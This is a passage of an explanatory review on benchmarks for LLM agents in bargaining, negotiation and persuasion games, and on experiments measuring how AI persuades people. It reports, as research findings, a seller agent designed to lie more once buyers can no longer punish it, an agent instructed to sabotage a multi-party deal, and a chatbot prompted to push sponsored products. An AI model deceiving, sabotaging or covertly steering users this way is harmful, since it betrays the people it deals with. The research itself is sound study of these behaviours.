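In the negotiation game, Alice owns a product worth V_A to her and V_B to Bob. Alice names a price in odd rounds and Bob in even rounds. A sale at price p gives Alice p − V_A and Bob V_B − p, and both get zero if there is no sale. Delay doesn't reduce either payoff. The instructions for human sellers make V_A concrete by adding another buyer, John, who will always pay exactly that amount.

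If Alice values the product at $80 and sells it for $105 to Bob, who values it at $120, she gains $25 and he gains $15. These gains add up to the whole surplus of $40.

When both values are known, changing only the number of rounds can, in theory, move the whole surplus from the seller to the buyer. In a one-round game, Alice can ask for $120, and Bob has no better alternative. In a ten-round game, Bob makes the last offer and can offer $80. He loses nothing by waiting, so he should refuse any higher price until then.

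The prediction is less clear if Alice doesn't know Bob's value. A classical result holds that a seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values should post a fixed price. *Sequential LLM Release* describes GLEE's sellers as knowing this distribution, but the instruction screen for human sellers says only that the buyer's value is unknown. The published list of values fills the gap for anyone who has read it. When prices are on a scale of $100, each party's value is $80, $100, $120 or $150. Suppose Alice's value is $80, she has only one round and she treats Bob's four possible values as equally likely:

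| Price Alice asks | Chance that Bob can gain or break even | Her gain from a sale | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 75% | $20 | $15 |
| $120 | 50% | $40 | $20 |
| $150 | 25% | $70 | $17.50 |

She should ask for $120. Srivastava and Aglan programmed their agent to use the list in a similar way, inferring the other side's value from a small set of possibilities. A model given only its instructions has a harder problem than an agent built with the list, even though the rules are identical.

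GLEE defines the fair price as the midpoint between the two values, and measures fairness by the distance from it:

Fairness = 1 − 4 × ((price − fair price) / M)²

Here M is the scale of the prices. In the example, M and the fair price are both $100, so a price of $105 has a fairness of 1 − 4 × 0.05² = 0.99. The formula divides by M rather than by the surplus, so at a price of $119, Alice takes $39 of the $40 surplus and fairness is still 0.86. If a player took the same proportion of the money in the bargaining game, fairness would be about 0.10. Average fairness is therefore not comparable between the two games.

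Efficiency in negotiation is either 0 or 1. It is 1 if the buyer values the product more and they trade at a price between the two values, or if the buyer does not value it more and they don't trade. The sale at $105 scores 1. A sale at $130 would score 0 because Bob would lose $10, even though Alice would gain $50, for a total surplus of $40. Economists would normally call that sale efficient but bad for Bob, and *Sequential LLM Release* likewise scores it 1. That paper also counts any outcome as efficient when the two values are equal, whereas GLEE's original definition requires any trade to be at exactly that value.

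The buyer and seller each have four possible values for the product, which gives 16 pairs. The buyer's value is higher in six pairs, the seller's is higher in six, and the two are equal in four. Ten of the 16 pairs therefore offer no gain from trade. If each pair came up equally often, an agent that refused every deal would have an average efficiency of 0.625. Its fairness score would be 1, the maximum, because failed negotiations count as fair.

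These ten pairs are still useful because they expose agents that accept losing deals. But an average over all 16 pairs combines an agent's ability to find good deals with its ability to refuse bad ones. Reporting the six pairs with gains from trade separately would show which ability an agent lacks.

### Persuading a buyer who cannot see the quality

The persuasion game has a fixed price, so Alice can influence the sale only through what she tells Bob. In each of 20 rounds, Alice has a new product that is good with probability p and worthless otherwise. She sees its quality and sends Bob a message, and Bob decides whether to buy. He learns the quality at the end of the round. The price is 1 and a good product is worth v to him, both in units of a currency scale M. Alice earns 1 for each sale, whatever the quality. Bob earns M × (v − 1) from a good product, loses M on a bad one and earns nothing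 if he declines.

Suppose half the products are good, v is 1.2 and M is $100. Bob then gains $20 on each good product he buys and loses $100 on each bad one. In a single round, Alice wants a sale whatever the quality, so she would send whichever message was most likely to produce one, and Bob should ignore it. An unknown product is worth 0.5 × $120 = $60 to him on average and costs $100, so he never buys, even though half the products are worth more to him than their price. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

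She would do better if she could bind herself to a rule that Bob knew and trusted. The best rule for her is to recommend every good product and to recommend a bad one with probability

q = min{p / (1 − p) × (v − 1), 1}

which is 0.2 here. On average, 20 rounds then bring 12 recommendations, 10 for good products and 2 for bad ones. A recommended product is worth 10/12 × $120 = $100 to Bob, exactly what it costs, so he is just willing to buy. If Alice lied any more often, he would stop buying.

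GLEE scores these games from counts. Let T be the number of rounds, n the number with a good product, k the number in which Bob bought a good product, and r the number in which he declined a bad one. Efficiency is k/n, the share of good products sold. Fairness is meant to be the share of bad products that Bob declined. Shapira and colleagues print its formula as r/(1 − n), which for the committed seller gives 8/(1 − 10) = −0.89, but a share can't be negative. *Sequential LLM Release*, which three of GLEE's authors wrote using the benchmark's own analysis pipeline, has r/(T − n) instead. This matches the description in words and gives 0.8, so the original denominator looks like a misprint rather than an error in the calculations. The corrected formula is still undefined when a game has no bad products, as is efficiency when a game has no good ones. Of 13,021 completed games, 41 had no bad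 products and 3 had no good ones, so the paper leaves out all 44.

The next table compares four ways the example could go over 20 rounds, with averages for 10 good and 10 bad products.

| What happens | Sales | Bob's total gain | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob ignores every message and never buys | 0 | $0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice is always honest and Bob believes her | 10 | $200 | 1 | 1 |
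| Alice commits to recommending 20% of bad products | 12 | $0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Alice recommends everything and Bob believes her | 20 | −$800 | 1 | 0 |

The committed seller has a fairness of 0.8, although Bob ends up no better off than if he had bought nothing. Fairness in this game measures protection from bad products, while in the other games it measures how the two sides divide the gains.

Alice cannot commit to a rule in GLEE, but the game is repeated, so a reputation for honesty could play a similar role. Some configurations have a single long-lived buyer who sees the whole history. In others, each buyer cares only about the current round and sees summary statistics, such as how often earlier buyers bought a bad product. In strict theory, though, a known final round undermines reputation. Alice has no future sales to protect in round 20, so Bob should ignore what she says then, which leaves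 her no reason to be honest in round 19, and so on back to the start. Actual players rarely reason this way. Srivastava and Aglan designed their seller to build trust early and to lie more freely once too few rounds remain for the buyer to punish it. The 20% figure is best read as the most lying that a well-informed buyer would tolerate, not as a forecast of what sellers will do.

Many configurations don't require persuasion. GLEE combines three probabilities of a good product (one third, 0.5 and 0.8) with five values of v (1.2, 1.25, 2, 3 and 4). In six of the 15 combinations, Bob gains on average by buying everything without reading the messages, and in three more he breaks even. If 80% of products are good, v is 4 and M is $100, Bob earns an average of $220 a round by buying every time, but his fairness score is 0 because he declines no bad products. Alice has to change Bob's mind only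 in the other six combinations, which account for 144 of the 360 persuasion configurations. A seller's average sales across all 360 are therefore a weaker measure of persuasive skill than they appear to be.

### The grid and the dataset

GLEE's 1,320 configurations are all the possible combinations of the values in this table.

| | Bargaining | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic values | Each player's discount factor: 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1 | Each player's value for the product: 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times M | Chance of a good product: 1/3, 0.5 or 0.8. Its value: 1.2, 1.25, 2, 3 or 4 |
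| Scale (M) | $100, $10,000 or $1 million | The same | The same |
| Horizon | 12 rounds or an undisclosed number | 1, 10 or an undisclosed number | Always 20 rounds, with a long-lived buyer or short-sighted ones |
| Information | Players know each other's discount factors, or don't | Players know each other's values, or don't | The seller knows what a good product is worth to the buyer, or doesn't |
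| Free text | Messages with offers, or offers alone | The same | Written messages, or a yes-or-no signal |
| Configurations | 384 | 576 | 360 |

Horizon, information and free text are meant to be comparable across the three games. Bargaining has two settings for each, which makes eight sets of rules. Combining these with 16 pairs of discount factors and three scales gives 384 configurations. Persuasion fits this scheme only loosely, because its length is fixed and the type of buyer varies instead. A finding about "longer games" therefore cannot apply to all three families in the same sense.

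Thirteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, played 80,100 of these games, containing 587,000 decisions and 9.77 million words. An earlier version of the paper reported 954,000 games among four models. Shapira and colleagues used one fixed prompt for each kind of game, because varying it within their budget would have meant fewer games per configuration. The dataset therefore cannot be used to measure how much the results depend on the prompt's wording.

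Persuasion accounts for 17% of the games but 68% of the decisions, because every persuasion game runs for 20 rounds. Any statistic calculated over all decisions therefore mostly describes persuasion. Bargaining games average only 2.8 recorded decisions, so most end long before the deadline in the twelfth round. The deadline can still affect play if agents anticipate it, but few games in the data reach it.

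GLEE also has far fewer games than possible combinations of models and configurations. Thirteen models can fill the two roles in 169 ways, counting each model's games against itself. Across 1,320 configurations, that makes 223,080 combinations, and GLEE has little more than one game for every three of them. The games are matched in their rules and prompts, but most pairs of models never met in most configurations. Shapira and colleagues therefore adjust statistically for the configurations each model played when they compare models.

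Dollar payoffs need some adjustment because a gain of $5,000 is half the money in one game and a tiny fraction in another. The GLEE Competition (2026), which ran the three games live in August 2026 with both people and agents as players, converted each payoff into a percentile among the payoffs earned in the same configuration and role, adjusted for the strength of the opponent. This changes what counts as good play. Srivastava and Aglan's agent at first opened by asking for less than half the money whenever the equilibrium of a game with a deadline favored the other side. Past payoffs clustered around equal splits, so an offer that was correct in theory would have earned a low percentile, and they raised the agent's opening demands.

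Even two games with the same configuration are matched only at the start. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents do better with a structured description of how their opponent is behaving. They could not replay the same opponent from the same point in a GLEE game with and without that description, so they built a separate simulator from equations, in which each strategy met the same situation and the same random events. This allowed an exact comparison, but only for opponents who behave as the equations assume.

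## What other kinds of test are there, and what does each measure?

GLEE's agents play against other models, whose replies are unrestricted, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a simulator that replaces the opponent with equations. Designers of other tests have faced the same choice of opponent. They also need a standard of correct play to judge agents against.

| Type of test | Opponent | Source of the right answer |
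|---|---|---|
| Board, card and matrix games | A search program, another model or nobody | The best move or equilibrium, found by calculation |
| Scored negotiations | Usually another model | Points that the experimenter assigned to each possible agreement |
| Scripted counterparts | A program with known rules | The best strategy against that program |
| Markets and groups | Many models at once | The largest total gain that the group could have achieved |

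### Games with a computable best move

In Nim, an experimenter can mark every move right or wrong without a judge, because the best move can be calculated. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The best move leaves an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, so only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two counters from the first heap turns it into 001 and makes every column even. The opponent's next move will make at least one column odd, and the player can always make them all even again, so a player who keeps doing this is certain to win.

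Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, used Nim as one of ten games, alongside others such as tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and an auction. In most of them the opponent was a search program that simulated 1,000 continuations before each move. The rules, the prompts and this opponent stayed the same for every model. Each pairing played 50 matches, with each side moving first in half of them, and the score was

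Relative advantage = (agent's total − opponent's total) / (agent's total + opponent's total)

An agent that wins 30 matches and loses 20 scores 10/50, or 0.2. In the four games without chance or hidden information, every model scored −1, the minimum, against the search program. All of them did much better against an opponent that moved at random. The results are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier, but they still show that researchers cannot rank models by testing them against an opponent that beats them all.

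The formula suits games with a winner and a loser. In a negotiation, two agents that gain $50 each both score 0, and so do two that gain $5 each. GTBench also includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-4 betrayed its opponent less often than CodeLlama, a weaker model, did, and so was further from the strategy that would have earned it the most. Duan and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made GPT-4 more cooperative. If so, its result reflects a tendency to cooperate more than a lack of skill.

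*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can solve games, without having them play an opponent. It covers all 144 types of game in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings, but each game appears four times among these because relabelling either player's actions does not change the game. The model has to name every equilibrium in which neither player acts at random, and a game may have none, one or two.

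GPT-4o was completely right 52% of the time, or 80% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, reached 99%, so single games of this type no longer separate strong models. Wang and colleagues made the test harder by combining games and requiring every answer to be right. Even strong models did worse as the number of games grew, but some of that decline would occur even if their accuracy on each game stayed the same. A model that is right 95% of the time on each game would get ten independent games all right only 60% of the time. Their nested games add a new difficulty, because the model must accept a worse result in one game to do better in a more important one.

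In some auctions, the best bid is the same whatever the other bidders do. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders should bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Someone who values it at $80 but bids $70 may lose to a bid of $75, missing a gain of $5. Someone who values it at $80 but bids $90 may have to pay $85, a loss of $5. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of auctions, but its bids were close, and the item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every auction. A score that counts only exact bids therefore exaggerates how much the second model's errors mattered.

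Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025. Models first played chess against each other, and the organisers later added poker and the deception game Werewolf. Nobody has solved chess, but chess programs play far better than any person, so an analyst can use one to grade each move. Game Arena's rankings, however, depend on results against other models.

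Most of these games are weak tests of how well an agent infers what another party wants, because the rules usually make that clear. An agent that finds an equilibrium may also earn little against opponents who don't play it, as with the $1 offer in the ultimatum game.

### Trading concessions

A negotiation over several issues tests whether agents can discover what the other side wants. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), the paper behind the EPFL dlab benchmark, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues gave each agent a private table of points for the possible terms of an agreement. On some issues the two sides wanted opposite things, and on others they wanted the same thing without knowing it. In some games, which negotiation researchers call integrative, the sides also differed in how much they cared about each issue.

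Suppose a landlord and a tenant must settle the rent and the move-in date. The landlord can score up to 70 points on the rent and 30 on the date, while the tenant can score up to 30 on the rent and 70 on the date. They want opposite things on both issues, and a compromise on either one gives each side a proportional share of its points for that issue.

| Agreement | Landlord | Tenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
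| Both issues settled halfway | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| Landlord's rent, tenant's date | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 | 140 |
| Tenant's rent, landlord's date | 0 + 30 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 60 |
| Landlord's choice on both | 70 + 30 = 100 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 100 |

From the halfway agreement, moving the rent by a tenth of its range in the landlord's favor gives the landlord 7 points and takes 3 from the tenant. Moving the date by a tenth of its range in the tenant's favor gives the tenant 7 points and takes 3 from the landlord. Making both changes leaves each side 4 points better off, and after five such exchanges both have 70. Neither side can see this opportunity in its own table, so they have to find it by asking questions or noticing which concessions the other side resists.

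The models that Davidson and colleagues tested in 2024 mostly missed opportunities for both sides to gain. When copies of the same model agreed on two opposed issues that they valued differently, their average score was between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.5 for an even split of everything. On a single issue where both sides wanted the same thing, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when it reached agreement, but it reached agreement in only 58% of games.

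The agents also kept private notes listing the offers they would accept and those they thought the other side would accept. If an agent believes that the tenant would settle for a June move-in and then offers May, it has conceded more than it thought necessary. The notes help distinguish a wrong belief about the other side from a failure to act on a correct one, if the notes reflect how the model actually chose its offer.

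### Opponents who make mistakes

The experimenter can fix the points, rules and prompts in such a negotiation, but not what the other model says. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from NegotiationArena, a set of three two-player games. GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an even split of some money, and GPT-3.5 answered with a trade that was impossible under the rules. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering most of its money. GPT-4 was partly responsible for its poor result, but it might not have made that offer to a more competent opponent.

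NegotiationArena also shows that two scores can rank the same models differently. In one game, a player starts with 25 units of one resource and 5 of another, the opponent starts with the reverse, and each tries to maximise its total. A player wins by gaining more units than the other. When GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 met, GPT-4 won 76% of the decided games in which it moved second, and Claude won 72% when it moved second. But Claude's average payoff when moving second was 2.45, compared with 1.38 for GPT-4. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often offered ten units of its plentiful resource for three of the scarce one, which it called diversifying. Such a trade would make sense if scarce units were worth more, but the score counts all units equally.

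When agents negotiate in free conversation, it can be hard to tell whether they made a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao at first undercounted agreements in unstructured negotiations because their program failed to recognise some. After they checked the transcripts, one model's success rate was about 97%, close to the 100% it achieved with a fixed message format. Other researchers have tried to make the scenarios more realistic. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), for example, adapts cases from business-school negotiation courses and includes people among the opponents.

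*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) used six parties instead of two. One proposes a project such as an airport, another funds it, and the rest include beneficiaries and opponents. They negotiate over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. About 55 deals do, so one chosen at random would succeed about 8% of the time. GPT-4 agents succeeded in 81% of games with the best prompt. When the experimenters changed the minimums so that only 17 deals could succeed, the rate dropped to 30%, which shows they can make the test harder as models improve.

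Agents can succeed in this test without negotiating well. Only the proposer can put forward the final deal, and a program votes on behalf of the other parties according to their points. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) had the proposer draft a deal without hearing from the other parties, and in many scenarios it did about as well as the full group. The proposer can guess from the parties' names, for instance, that an environmental league wants strict protections. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could guess 61% of the parties' preferred options before any discussion.

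García and colleagues ran this comparison with only two models, neither among the strongest available, but it suggests that the success rate partly measures common sense about what such parties usually want. An experimenter could check this by giving some parties preferences that their names do not suggest. For example, an environmental group could care mostly about jobs, which would give agents that listened an advantage over those that guessed.

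### A counterpart with known rules

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, replaced the other model with a program they had written. The tested agent buys or sells one item, and the program plays the other side. At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a hidden type, made up of its reservation value, how urgently it wants a deal, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts a price worse than its reservation value. It is more likely to accept other offers if they are generous, if it is in a hurry or if the deadline is near. If it makes a counteroffer, it chooses the price by the formula

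New price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation value) + random noise

For example, ignoring the noise, a seller with a reservation value of $60 that last asked for $100 would come down to $90 if λ were 0.25, then to $82.50. Urgency raises λ, and a large concession by the tested agent lowers it, so an agent that concedes quickly gets smaller concessions in return. After the program chooses each move, a language model, GPT-5.2, puts it into words.

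Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, nearly all among the strongest available in spring 2026, and three simple rule-based agents. Each faced the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same values, types and random draws. In a third of these, no price could suit both sides. The table shows six of the models and the best rule-based agent, which moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. All the figures come from the negotiations in which a deal was possible.

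| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus when it closed a deal | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

The deal rate no longer separates the stronger models. All but GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of possible deals, and the fixed rule closed as many as the best of them. The models' shares of the surplus differ far more. GLM-5.1 closed the fewest deals among the stronger models but got the most from each one. When no deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to one, and the other did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Some models still occasionally offered or accepted prices beyond their own limits.

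Even a perfect negotiator could not take the whole surplus, because it would not know the seller's lowest acceptable price. The researchers therefore calculated a reference strategy, called an oracle, that uses the program's rules and the probability of each type but has to infer the actual type from the program's behavior. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and has one offer left, and the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $50 or $80. An offer of $50 succeeds half the time and earns $25 on average. An offer of $80 always succeeds but earns only $20, so the buyer should offer $50. The oracle makes calculations like this one, working backward from the last round and updating the odds after each reply. The best models achieved about 77% of the oracle's result.

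To find out why models did badly, Zhang and colleagues gave some of them the correct odds for each type in every round in one condition, and the type itself in another. In the example, a buyer who wrongly thinks the $80 seller is twice as likely as the $50 seller would offer $80 and earn $20. With the correct odds, it should earn $25. If it knew the seller's value, it could offer exactly that and earn $35 on average. An agent that still does badly with this information is choosing poor offers.

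GPT-4o-mini was such an agent, since 98% of its shortfall remained after it learned the type. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correct odds removed only 1% of the shortfall, and learning the type removed another 130%. These percentages show which information helps a model, but they can add up to more than 100% because the oracle never learns the type. Similarly, the informed buyer earns $35, more than the $25 that the best strategy earns without that knowledge.

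The scripted counterpart also let the researchers test how models respond to wording. Some versions of the program sent messages that revealed its stance, and others followed the same pricing rules but sent neutral messages. All 13 models earned less when the messages revealed the stance, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus. The researchers explain this by saying that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and hostile ones unsettled them. The effect of wording would be hard to isolate with an unscripted opponent, because a model that writes friendlier messages may also make different offers.

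The tested agent's words do not affect the prices offered by the scripted opponent in TERMS-Bench. An agent that explains its budget or invents a rival offer gets the same price as one that sends only a number. In NegotiationArena, a GPT-4 agent told to act desperate and beg raised its payoff by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4, an effect TERMS-Bench could not have detected. Unscripted opponents are therefore necessary for testing persuasion in negotiation, while scripted ones are better for finding out why an agent accepted a bad price.

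The program's behavior draws on research into how people negotiate, but nobody fitted it to records of actual negotiations. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with price ranges based on 831 Amazon products, and the ranking of the 11 models they retested changed little (correlation 0.90). This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one set of invented prices, but weaker evidence that it would hold against other opponents, because the opponent followed the same program in both tests.

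### Markets and groups

In a market, an agent also has to decide whom to approach and when to stop looking. Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft released in late 2025, simulates a market where some agents act for customers and others for businesses. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay for what they choose. The experimenters assign the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, so they can add up the customers' gains and compare the total with what the best possible purchases would yield. The strongest models came close to that maximum when the search results were ideal. But the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, a bias that a test with a single seller could not have revealed. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

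The 2024 Concordia contest tested cooperation in groups. Contestants submitted agents that faced unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling and organising a strike. The contest used Concordia, a Google DeepMind program in which agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language and a language model, acting as the game master, decides what happens. Agents can therefore try actions that no designer listed in advance, but the game master's errors, such as misreading a promise or letting an implausible plan succeed, affect their scores.

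Researchers can replace the agents in one role and leave the rest alone to find out which agent was responsible for a good or bad result, since total gain doesn't show this. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' six-party negotiation, the success rate fell from 81% to 50% when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the proposer, and to 62% when it replaced GPT-4 in the roles of the beneficiaries. The proposer may well matter more, but with about 20 games per condition, the difference between 50% and 62% could easily be due to chance.

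They also told one agent to sabotage the deal. Success fell to 63% when the agent chose its victim and to 58% when the experimenters named one. The saboteur harmed its victim most when its preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder, because the three then formed a powerful coalition. Two-player games cannot show this kind of harm, since a coalition against someone needs at least three parties.

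A large market also provides fewer independent observations than it has agents. If 100 customers deal with the same businesses, one business that replies quickly can affect many of their purchases. The experimenter therefore needs to run the whole market many times, which is expensive. Restarting saved markets, as BazaarBench does, costs less, but continuations of the same market share its history, so they are not independent either.

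## How is persuasion of people measured?

In a simulated game, a program can record whether a seller persuaded a buyer, because the outcome is a sale whose value the experimenter has set. A person who discusses immigration with a model has no assigned payoffs, and any change in their opinion may be large, small or temporary. The experimenter has to decide what counts as persuasion, then estimate what the person would have thought or done without the conversation.

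Researchers mostly measure one of four things. The first is an attitude, meaning how strongly someone supports something, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The second is a belief about a fact, which can be right or wrong. The third is a choice with money at stake, where a bad choice leaves the participant worse off. The fourth is a real action, such as signing a petition in one's own name, which has consequences outside the study. One of these can change without the others, since people may come to favor a cause without doing anything for it, or sign a petition they already agreed with.

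### The basic experiment

Experimenters usually ask people for their view, assign them at random to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and ask again afterwards. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average changes:

Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

In the following invented example, people rate a policy from 0 to 100. One group talks to a model that argues for the policy, and the other talks to a model about travel.

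| Average rating | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| Conversation about travel | 41 | 45 | 44 |

The treated group moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 4 without hearing any argument, so the effect is 8 points. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment makes the groups alike except by chance, so the control group's change estimates how much the treated group would have changed without the argument. Company logs lack this counterfactual. After a month, the effect is (47 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 4 points, half the initial effect.

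Attitudes can shift in control groups too, so a shift after talking with a model isn't necessarily persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which covered 835 people, those who talked with GPT-4 shifted by an average of 0.055 on the study's attitude scale, while the control group shifted by 0.056. People who talked with two models trained to persuade shifted by about 0.18, or 0.12 to 0.13 after subtracting the control group's shift.

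The measured effect of persuasion depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chat with a model about travel. Half the topics in that study concern AI chatbots, so merely using one might change people's views. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, has control participants record a short statement of their own opinions, which accounts for the effect of simply thinking about the issue. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by giving the control group cards with information that favors one side. The same model could have a large effect relative to a chat about travel and a small one relative to these cards, so effect sizes from different studies are hard to compare.

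Comparing two persuaders takes far more people than showing that one of them works. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an 8-point effect takes about 100 people per group, but detecting a 3-point difference between two persuaders takes about 700 per group.

### Models against human persuaders

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in short debates against another person or GPT-4. The researchers assigned each participant a side at random, and gave some opponents the participant's age, political affiliation and other personal details. With these details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no details. If 40% of people would otherwise have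 ended above some level of agreement, an 81% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 55%. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study cannot establish that the personal details helped GPT-4. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without them, but *Author Correction* (2026) replaced that result because of a calculation error. The corrected analysis estimated that the details raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, which includes no effect.

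The study also had no group that skipped the debate. In every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they were arguing for. One opponent could therefore count as more persuasive than another just because participants moved less in that direction when debating it.

A much larger study found that personal details help only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Across the conditions tested, conversation moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Prompting the model to supply facts and evidence moved attitudes 2.3 points more than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

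Whether models persuade better than people depends on the models and people compared. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no overall difference (0.02 standard deviations). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human competition. Its elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues, researched them for about eight hours each and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved attitudes in text conversations, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

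| Persuader | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at each point in their own earlier conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results.

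The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The limits changed the pace of the conversation as well as the number of claims, so the result does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But it suggests that the advantage could shrink in spoken conversation, where a model can't deliver 300 words at once.

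In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A benchmark that measures attitudes only at the end of the conversation would miss this decline.

### Changing minds and prompting action

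In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk with 14,779 UK adults about real petitions. They counted a participant as signing only if that person completed a form with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

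Prompting the model to provide facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised petition signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second study. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did.

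The researchers also report that effects on attitudes and effects on signing were uncorrelated across conditions. The correlation was 0.05 in the first study, but with only 15 conditions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The reversal in how well the factual prompt worked is better evidence that the two outcomes differ.

Facts about an action may still prompt people to take it. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised the average gift by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

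Researchers also measure persuasion by what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them. The difference of 34 percentage points between the two chatbots is the effect of persuasion, separate from any effect of the chat format. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, the chatbot could not have achieved this just by recommending better books.

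Readers could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between conditions, so the promotion did not noticeably lower how much readers valued their choice. In a pilot, nearly everyone took $2 instead of the book, which suggests that few readers cared much about which book they chose. People might be harder to steer when they care more about the choice.

### Replacing the person with a model

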